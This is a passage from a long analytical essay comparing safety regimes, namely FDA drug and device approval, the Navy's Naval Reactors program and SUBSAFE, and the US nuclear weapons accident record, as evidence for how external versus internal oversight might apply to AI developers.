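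A 2015 study by Andrew Geller and colleagues attributed about 23,000 US emergency visits a year to supplements, which can be sold without FDA approval. Medicines account for more than a million. But medicines are far more potent and sicker people take them, so these totals are a poor measure of the value of approval. The case for requiring approval here is that somebody has tested the medicines, so doctors can weigh the known harms against a demonstrated benefit.

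### Reviews against the clock

In the decades after thalidomide, FDA drug reviews became slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for its decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA could still refuse a drug but had less time to decide, so the deadlines are a test of how carefully a regulator has to work.

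Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They first reported that 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3 percent of the others. FDA staff found errors in the analysis. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five warnings, said that the FDA's records had gaps too, and published revised figures of 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missed warnings had been enough to inflate a threefold difference to nearly fivefold.

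Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would win approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak shifted too.

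They then followed 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. They suspected that the rush cut short late discussions about warnings and how to manage a drug's risks. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as difficult, and the analysis adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Both points count against the alternative explanation that difficult drugs take longest and so pile up at the deadline.

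Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later corrected what they called clear errors in the data. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they also accounted for other plausible causes and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so he had a stake in the answer as well as close knowledge of the records.

A separate group, Downing, Shah and colleagues, found partial support for a deadline effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers every new drug the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, so speed itself does not seem to be the problem, since some drugs are easy to judge. A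 real but modest deadline effect looks more likely than none, and it would mean that a regulator's contribution depends on its time and staff as well as its legal power.

### Devices approved first in Europe

Medical devices allow a comparison between a stricter and a looser approval system. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) identified 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in the European Union between 2005 and 2010 and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. During the period they studied, a company could sell a high-risk device in the EU once a private certifying body accepted that it was safe and performed as intended. The FDA generally also asked for evidence that such a device helped patients.

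Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27 percent) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 percent) approved first in the US. After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the hazard of an alert or recall, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2. The EU-first group included 103 devices with no US approval. Some of these may be products that a stricter regulator keeps off the market, either because it refuses them or because the company never applies.

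But companies chose where to launch, and those with weaker evidence had good reason to start in Europe. The figures therefore reflect both the regulator's effect and the kind of device companies brought to it. Recalls are also an awkward measure of strictness. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared devices within the United States and found that those with full FDA approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared by a lighter route. The FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, such as implants that keep people alive, so the higher hazard doesn't show that careful review makes devices dangerous. Hwang's comparison is fairer because both groups came from the same broad classes of device, but it cannot remove the problem entirely.

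The FDA's stricter approach may also have protected Europeans. A researcher interviewed in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* said European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American trial results before recommending a device. If so, the FDA's demand for evidence achieved more than the gap between the two systems shows.

### How strong the record is

The comparisons so far suggest that the FDA makes medicines safer than they would otherwise be, but they don't show whether medicines are as safe as the argument about AI developers assumes. Of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 71, or 32 percent, had at least one new safety event over a median of 11.7 years. Most events were new boxed warnings or safety communications, and the FDA or the manufacturer withdrew only three drugs for safety reasons. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines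 Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a later study of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, in which 23.2 percent had safety actions and 1.4 percent were withdrawn for safety reasons.

Some of this is unavoidable because trials are limited in size and length. Most of the main trials behind an approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a 10 percent chance of producing a case. Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases. A regulator can demand larger trials, but at some point the only way to learn more is to let people take the drug and monitor them carefully.

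A new warning is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that reviewers missed something or that monitoring worked. Nicholas Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the study could not show whether the "right number" of events was coming to light. The count also depends on what qualifies as a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent, but that figure includes lesser warnings. The FDA had also knowingly approved these drugs on early evidence because the patients had few alternatives.

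Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is the hardest case for both explanations of the safety record. Merck had one of the best reputations in the industry. Its former president George W. Merck had said in 1950 that medicine was for people rather than profits, and in 1987 the company began giving its river blindness drug free to anyone who needed it. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. In 2000, a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients showed several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart.

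The published report of that trial left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an expression of concern only in December 2005, after lawsuits had revealed internal documents. The FDA had received the fuller data before the label was changed, but at the time it lacked the power to order a change. It spent about a year negotiating with Merck before the new label appeared in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another of its trials showed a higher risk of heart attack and stroke than with a placebo. By then some 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

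Merck saw itself as an ethical company, but it still favored the convenient explanation of a worrying result about a very profitable drug. This does not refute the case for a generative culture, because a company can be generous to the poor without being good at hearing bad news about its products. But outsiders were wrong to take Merck's reputation as evidence of safety. The FDA did little better, and the evidence that settled the matter came from inside the company.

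In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and require follow-up studies. In the study of 560 drugs, the time to a first safety action did not differ significantly before and after the law. Among drugs whose problems emerged within five years, however, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. According to AJMC, the researchers did not design the study to establish cause, but this pattern is what one would expect if the new powers helped.

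### What refusal costs

Safety records leave out the people who died because a useful drug arrived late or never. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) built the best-known case against the 1962 amendments around this omission in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. About 40 new drugs a year reached the US market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's statistical model of drug introductions, based on the earlier period, predicted that the old rate would have continued, so he attributed the shortfall to the law. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated that the law caused a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

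William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, added evidence of a "drug lag", in which many medicines reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker severely restricted its use in the mid-1970s.

Critics replied that Peltzman had blamed the law for a decline with several causes. New drugs had also become scarcer in countries that had not passed it. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, regulation may have halved American research productivity, a serious loss but well short of the whole decline. Peltzman's count also treated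 every new drug alike, although the later review of pre-1962 products suggests that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. His calculation concerned the proof of effectiveness that Congress added in 1962 and largely did not assess the safety requirement of 1938.

How much harm a regulator does also depends on how it works. After 1992, deadlines and extra reviewers removed much of the delay. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. If that is roughly right, the FDA had been too slow before 1992, even allowing for some extra safety problems with drugs approved near the deadlines. The trials are still expensive. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, puts the cost of the process at more than $1.1 billion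 per drug and argues that companies develop fewer drugs as a result.

Some critics would keep the safety test but let companies gather proof of effectiveness after a drug is on sale. According to RAPS, Patricia Zettler, Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues respond that evidence gathered after approval is too often poor, and that patients without other options already have legal routes to unproven drugs. The record of unfinished follow-up studies supports their first point. For a serious disease, safety is also hard to judge without knowing the benefit, because a risk worth taking for a cancer cure is unacceptable in a drug that does nothing.

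### The FDA since 2025

Recent disruption at the FDA could test the agency's value. It lost a large part of its staff in 2025, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 posts were still vacant in November 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post at the last moment (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Sara Brenner is now acting head, and some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term.

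The agency has also changed how it reviews drugs. In 2025 it began offering vouchers that promised decisions within one or two months for drugs it considered national priorities, a controversial program that it has since shelved, according to RAPS's *This Week*. In October 2026 it announced a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) said the plan might make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 6,763 studies linked to new drugs and found that the number supporting each approval had declined steadily since 2016.

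None of this removed the FDA's power to refuse, and it is too early to see any effect on patients. In the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time from approval to a first safety event was 4.2 years, so most problems with drugs approved in 2026 would not surface until about 2030. Even then, the number of safety events may mislead, because an agency short of staff could miss dangers in drugs already on sale as well as in new applications, and so issue fewer warnings.

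## Naval reactors: a regulator inside the organization

Unlike the FDA, which licenses drugs that other organizations make, Naval Reactors designs and buys the US Navy nuclear propulsion plants it regulates, and helps choose the people who run them. No outside body licenses its reactors, yet it reports no reactor accident in seven decades of operation. If internal culture can produce a strong safety record without outside licensing, Naval Reactors is the most likely example.

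### One director in two departments

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, built the program from the late 1940s and ran it for 34 years. He held one post in the Navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled the country's nuclear technology, so he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in Executive Order 12344, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reproduces in full. Under the order, one person directs the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and needs the president's approval. The term is eight years, unless the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy agree to shorten or extend it. The director supervises the program's two laboratories,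 has a say in who operates the reactors, and writes and enforces the standards for reactor safety and radiation.

A president can normally cancel an executive order, but in 1984 Congress provided that this one would stay in force until changed by law. In December 2025, Congress moved the provision to a new section of the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* and kept it in force.

The director exercises power at the sites through field offices. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) describes the staff at the laboratories and training sites as reporting directly to headquarters. In 2003, each laboratory had about 70 of these staff and each shipyard had between 6 and 20. They could arrive unannounced on any shift and stop unsafe work.

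Storm Kauffman, then the program's director of reactor safety, said at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003) that if a field representative shut down a training reactor, nobody could restart it until the head of Naval Reactors agreed. He said such orders were very rare, because people at the sites knew how serious one would be and usually stopped the work themselves. Drug companies similarly drop weak products before the FDA can refuse them.

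To its contractors, Naval Reactors is an outside regulator. Private companies run the laboratories and build many of the ships, and the director must personally authorize the startup of each new ship's reactor. Only the program's headquarters, which had about 380 people in 2003, regulates itself.

### Who can overrule headquarters

Several outside bodies have some connection with naval reactors, but none has the power over them that the FDA has over new drugs.

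| Body | Power over Naval Reactors |
|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | None, because the program is outside its remit |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its reactor safety committee | Review new designs, but do not license them |
| Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that includes the program | No authority over the functions that the executive order gives the director |
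| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Can investigate and publish |
| State and federal environmental regulators | Can audit matters that the law has not assigned to the program |
| Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy | Can jointly end the director's term |
| Congress | Sets the budget and can change the law |

The exemptions are deliberate. In the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress excluded every facility and activity under the executive order from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's remit. Even at the weapons plants, the board can only give advice, and it invited Naval Reactors to its 2003 meeting as a model to learn from. The U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* gives the head of the NNSA authority over all of that agency's programs except the director's functions. Another section of the Code exempts the program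 from the Energy Department's worker-safety regulations for contractors.

The NRC examines the classified safety analysis of each new naval reactor design and compares particular features with the best commercial practice. But the Atomic Energy Act exempts military reactors from licensing, so Naval Reactors can legally proceed over the NRC's objections. NASA's study of the program found that the only outside assessments of reactor safety were these reviews and occasional GAO investigations.

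The GAO carried out the most thorough of those investigations in the early 1990s. Over 14 months it had free access to the program's laboratories, training reactors and records, and it told Congress it had found no significant deficiencies. The investigation covered land-based sites but not the ships.

Congress has mattered more for protecting Rickover than for judging reactor designs. In the early 1950s the Navy twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of other captains until the Navy reconsidered. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, recalls that Congress deeply respected Rickover, while much of the Navy and the defense industry despised him. Because the Navy could not easily remove him, he was free to refuse what it wanted.

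### How a decision gets through

NASA described how Naval Reactors handles a proposed technical change. A laboratory writes a recommendation without asking what headquarters would like to hear, and it must record any dissent and explain why it rejected that dissent. An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and sends it to specialists in every field it touches. Each specialist checks whether the action is sound in their own field and whether it makes sense overall. The director gets a pink copy of the draft at the same time and can put the reply on hold. If the engineers cannot agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears both sides before deciding.

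Naval Reactors headquarters combines technical authority with responsibility for schedules, although people often credit the program with separating them. Project officers and technical experts report to the same director, and the safety section has no special veto. NASA noticed that in this respect Naval Reactors looked more like the space shuttle program than like the Navy's other submarine safety program. The reporting structure alone therefore cannot explain why Naval Reactors has done better than the shuttle program.

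Everyone in the program's management, even the head of public communications, has technical training. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, by Krahn, a former engineer in the program who later worked for the safety board, contrasts its "technical direction" with the "management oversight" practiced elsewhere in the Energy Department. Naval Reactors wants its engineers to be as capable as the contractors' best, so that they can spot a weak proposal instead of relying on the contractor's word. It eventually hired most of them straight from college and trained them itself. Rickover also kept officers in their jobs longer than a normal Navy tour, which ruined their chances of promotion. Many left the Navy and stayed in the program as civilians, so their careers no longer depended on pleasing the fleet.

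The program also tries to learn about trouble while it is still minor. A ship's captain writes to the director every three months, and contractors and field offices report at least every two weeks. Crews and sites must report departures from normal operation, and other parts of the program also receive these reports. By 1991, staff at the nine land-based reactors had filed 12,000 of them. The GAO read more than 1,700 and found mostly trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose wires. This is a good sign if it means that staff readily report small problems, but it cannot rule out a serious event that nobody reported.

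Rickover's stated principles fit these procedures. He held that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", and that a person could delegate it without losing any of it. He wanted staff to argue forcefully for views they did not share, and to put important arguments on paper, where weak reasoning was easier to see. When asked why he cared so much about safety, he said he wanted everything he made to be safe enough for his own son to operate.

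These are the habits of a generative culture, but Rickover was not gentle in creating them. He interviewed every prospective officer personally and had the front legs of the candidate's chair shortened to see how they coped with sliding forward. Williams calls him abrasive and unforgiving of mediocrity. People could bring him bad news because he disliked answers meant to please him, but they also knew he would find out if they hid it.

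The program's account of itself deserves some caution. Kauffman, who testified to the safety board, also signed NASA's report to confirm that its description of Naval Reactors was accurate. The layers of checking have also missed some lapses. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors over cheating on qualification exams at a training site in South Carolina. Neither episode damaged a reactor, but the program depends on honest reports and well-trained operators, and the cheating had gone on unnoticed for at least seven years.

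### What the record counts

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 it had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and over 177 million miles traveled on nuclear power, with 97 reactors in service. By July 2026 the distance had passed 179 million miles, according to Williams, who heads the NNSA. He wrote that during this period no American vessel had suffered a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

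This is a lot of experience, but it does not show that the risk is close to zero. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, 7,600 reactor-years without one make a rate above about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year (roughly 3 divided by 7,600) unlikely, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 97 reactors running, that rate would produce an accident about once every 26 years.

Williams's wording allows for releases that did no known harm. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine *Houston* had leaked traces of radioactivity for about two years. The record also excludes harm that did not come from a reactor. The nuclear submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard, but those losses count against the Navy's submarine safety record rather than its reactor safety record.

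Rates of ordinary workplace injury are also low. Mueller and colleagues report 0.73 recordable injuries or illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, compared with 2.6 across US general industry in 2024. But their figures cover laboratories and training sites, where many staff are engineers and scientists. They exclude the shipyards, where other parts of the Navy are responsible for non-radiation workplace hazards.

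### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

*Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test in April 1963, killing 129 people. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably burst, and that the spray had damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew could not restore power quickly enough to drive the submarine upward. They also failed to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, apparently because ice had blocked the air lines. Some former submariners think an electrical fault came first.

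During *Thresher*'s last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, and about 14 percent of those fell below standard. Despite this warning, it did not test the rest. Outside the reactor plant, nobody with the power to keep the submarine in port had insisted that it do so.

The reactor rules may have made things worse. They required a slow, careful restart after a shutdown, which protected the reactor but left the submarine without propulsion. Naval Reactors later approved a faster procedure. A safety authority that considers only its own hazard can increase another in this way. Kauffman told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that the program has to balance the safety of the reactor, the ship, its crew and the public, and that no single set of requirements can serve all four.

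Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if it gets in. Before certifying a submarine, the Navy requires records proving that the critical parts are the right ones and that workers installed and tested them properly. Unlike Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE separates technical authority from responsibility for schedules. According to NASA, a manager who wants to change something must choose among options that an independent chief engineer considers technically acceptable, and a separate office checks compliance.

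The Navy counts 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, in 1968. Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank, but it was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had postponed much of the certification work so the submarine could return to sea sooner.

The contrast exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats from before the Second World War. Between the end of that war and SUBSAFE's creation, the Navy lost three submarines in 18 years, one of them after a battery explosion and another in a collision. SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented either. Even so, the fleet has made many deep dives in more than 60 years without losing a certified submarine, and that record is hard to dismiss. The Navy kept many of the same shipyards and people, but it appears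 to have become safer once someone inside it could refuse to certify a submarine.

SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors divide responsibility in opposite ways, so neither arrangement can be essential to a good safety record. But both demand evidence that the work meets the rules, and both can reject the work.

### The rest of the fleet

In 2017 two Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in the western Pacific. Seven sailors died on the *Fitzgerald* in June and ten on the *John S. McCain* in August. Neither ship had a reactor, so Naval Reactors had no authority over how their crews trained or when they sailed. The GAO found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Their commanders had kept ships at sea with short-handed, overworked crews by accepting the risk in writing.

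By contrast, the deputy director of Naval Reactors, Thomas Beckett, told the safety board in 2003 that the program's usual answer to a request for an exception was "No waiver will be entertained." If a requirement proved too narrow, the program preferred to rewrite it. After the collisions, the Navy asked the director of Naval Reactors, Admiral James Caldwell, to decide whom to discipline.

Both sides of this comparison are in the Navy, but they differ in many other ways. The destroyers were working in crowded shipping lanes for a command that had too few ships for its missions, while running a reactor does not involve avoiding other vessels. A closer comparison is between running the reactor and navigating on the same submarine. Naval Reactors selects and trains the captain and most of the officers, but it does not oversee navigation.

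Submarines have had serious navigation accidents. In 2001 the *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and sank it, killing nine people. In 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring many others. The *Connecticut* struck another undersea mountain in 2021, and the Navy concluded that the crew could have prevented it. None of these accidents damaged a reactor.

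If Naval Reactors' safety came mainly from the attitudes of the people it selected, those attitudes should have made their navigation safer too. They may have to some extent, but nobody knows how many accidents other officers would have had. Still, the contrast with the reactor record suggests that careful people are not enough without the procedures, inspections and authority used for the reactor. Navigation is also harder to control from headquarters, because the surroundings keep changing.

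### Reactors under other management

The Soviet navy had a much worse reactor record. In 1961 the submarine *K-19* lost cooling to one of its reactors, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1968 a reactor failure on *K-27* killed nine. In 1985 workers refueling *K-431* near Vladivostok accidentally started a runaway nuclear reaction, and the explosion killed ten people.

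The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, and most of them had two reactors. Three fatal accidents are also few for a statistical comparison. If the two navies had faced the same risk and run their reactors for the same time, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three accidents were Soviet. Other Soviet accidents, including uncontrolled reactor startups on *K-11* in 1965 and *K-140* in 1968, make chance a less likely explanation.

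The difference could have many causes. Soviet planners rushed early submarines to sea, factories delivered poor parts, and several ministries, design bureaus and the navy shared responsibility. *K-19* had no adequate backup cooling system. The Soviet navy had no close equivalent of Naval Reactors, but it also lacked American manufacturing quality and a Congress willing to listen to a troublesome engineer, so this comparison cannot separate the regulator's effect from that of other differences between the countries.

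An accident in Idaho is a more useful comparison because it involved the same government. In January 1961, a small Army reactor called SL-1 exploded during maintenance and killed its three operators. One of them had pulled the central control rod, which limits the nuclear reaction, too far out by hand. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both SL-1 and the Navy's reactors, but Rickover had no authority over SL-1.

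In SL-1, one misplaced rod could start a runaway reaction. Krahn writes that Naval Reactors normally requires a reactor to be able to shut down safely with one rod stuck out of the core. A reactor that met this rule would not have exploded as SL-1 did. The regulator was again not the only difference, since the Army reactor was a simpler machine for remote bases and had a smaller budget. Still, the Army reactor was built with a fatal weakness that another part of the government had a rule against.

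### Culture, command and circumstances

The program has advantages that have little to do with its culture. For fiscal year 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors, and the Navy pays for the ships separately. The companies running the laboratories receive a fixed fee, so they gain nothing by finishing early or cutting corners. The Navy also has its own reasons to avoid an accident. Its crews live within yards of the reactors. Its nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and many of these might refuse them after a serious radioactive release.

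The reactors also have large safety margins and respond slowly to faults. NASA found that this made a rapid disaster unlikely, whereas a failure on the shuttle could become catastrophic in moments. Naval Reactors also avoids changing a design unless it sees a clear benefit. By 2003 it had developed 27 plant designs for 210 ships, applying the lessons of each design to the next. Much of its clean record therefore comes from improving a familiar kind of machine.

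The program's directors chose stable designs and wide margins, and they could defend that choice against people who wanted something lighter, cheaper or faster. Beckett admitted to the safety board that pressure to "do more with less" existed in the program as it did everywhere. He recalled that the first prototype had so many automatic safety cutoffs that it kept shutting down, and that Rickover disabled some of them. The director could loosen the rules as well as tighten them without needing anyone outside the program to agree.

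The comparisons suggest that internal authority explains the safety record better than culture alone. Safety improved similarly under SUBSAFE, which has a different structure, and the same people can make mistakes in submarine navigation, where Naval Reactors is not in charge. The case also suggests that dangerous work can be made safe without an outside gatekeeper, since headquarters has had advisers and auditors but no outside body that could refuse its designs.

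Naval Reactors depends on outsiders for its independence. Congress saved Rickover's career, fixed his successors' powers in law and still funds the program. An ordinary safety department has none of this protection. A director's independence also does not guarantee good conduct. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder that his office oversaw.

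The program's early years best show how it handled exploratory work, and one of its main experiments failed. The second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised higher performance than water. Leaks kept part of its steam system out of use. Rickover decided that sodium plants were too complex and too hard to repair, and the Navy replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one after less than two years at sea. He could abandon the design because *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, was already running well with a water-cooled reactor.

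## Nuclear weapons: near accidents and overseers who can only advise

Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as its naval reactors, but nobody in the weapons program had powers like Rickover's. People who call the weapons program safe usually mean that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The plants and laboratories that make the weapons have a separate, much worse safety record. Their outside overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), has no say over the safety of weapon designs, so its oversight cannot explain the lack of accidental detonations.

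Neither record includes deliberate explosions, one of which was the field's clearest failure in exploratory work. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died.

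### Thirty-two accidents

The Defense Department lists 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. It compiled the list after the last one, a missile explosion in Arkansas, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The total depends on what counts as an accident. The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which reprints the department's summaries, mentions a warhead that fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship in 1966. The department called that a "significant incident" and left it off the list. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

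Many of the early accidents are no evidence about the safety of later weapons. In 11 of the first 12, up to February 1958, no bomb had its nuclear core in place, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The military then adopted "sealed-pit" weapons, which permanently contained the core and were ready for immediate use. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an August 1958 briefing for President Eisenhower put the probability close to zero. Four later accidents tested these assessments.

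| Accident | What happened | Why there was no nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 | A B-52 bomber broke up in flight and dropped two hydrogen bombs | A switch stayed on "safe" in one bomb; in the other, the impact turned the switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts |
| Palomares, Spain, 1966 | A B-52 hit a tanker aircraft while refueling; the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium | The explosives went off unevenly and did not compress the cores enough |
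| Thule, Greenland, 1968 | A B-52 caught fire and crashed on sea ice; the conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium | As at Palomares |
| Damascus, Arkansas, 1980 | A technician dropped a heavy socket, which pierced a missile's fuel tank; hours later the missile exploded, killing one man and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo | The warhead's explosives did not go off |

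The Goldsboro crash set off steps that normally required a crew member, such as pulling out safety pins. The bomb that came closest to detonating landed intact under its parachute, and its arming switch prevented the explosion, as designed. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started and it was not close to detonating. But its switch had turned to "armed", which showed that a crash could defeat the device that had stopped the first bomb from exploding. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

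### Luck or good defenses

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used this history to compare two theories. The Berkeley group's research on high-reliability organizations suggested that backup systems, training and constant learning could keep a hazardous operation very safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to recover. Sagan found a long series of near disasters in the archives and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better, although the lack of a catastrophe had made nuclear weapons seem like an easy case for the Berkeley view.

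Some of Sagan's examples involve safeguards that created new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule was there partly to watch an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the station from a broken communications link. If the plane had hit the station, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the plane, as they would have expected in an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

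Sagan also argued that the military learned too little from its mistakes, because units had reasons to hide them and secrecy kept outsiders from asking. An early study by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, supports this. According to the National Security Archive, its apparent author, the physicist Carl Carlson, had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services in 1959. He recommended a channel for sending all accident reports to the Atomic Energy Commission.

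Todd La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group's position. The group had described how some organizations avoid serious failures for long periods, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. The military did learn some lessons. In 1968 it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, partly because of the crashes at Palomares and Thule.

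Near accidents can reflect luck or good defenses, so a better test is which safeguard held and whether engineers had designed it for that kind of accident. At Palomares and Thule, conventional explosives went off in bombs that engineers had designed to prevent a nuclear explosion in that situation, so the engineers deserve much of the credit. Luck mattered more at Goldsboro, where the crash left one bomb's switch on "safe" but moved the other's. By this standard, Sagan is right that the clean record overstates how safe the weapons were, though good design also contributed to that record.

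### What one-point safety requires

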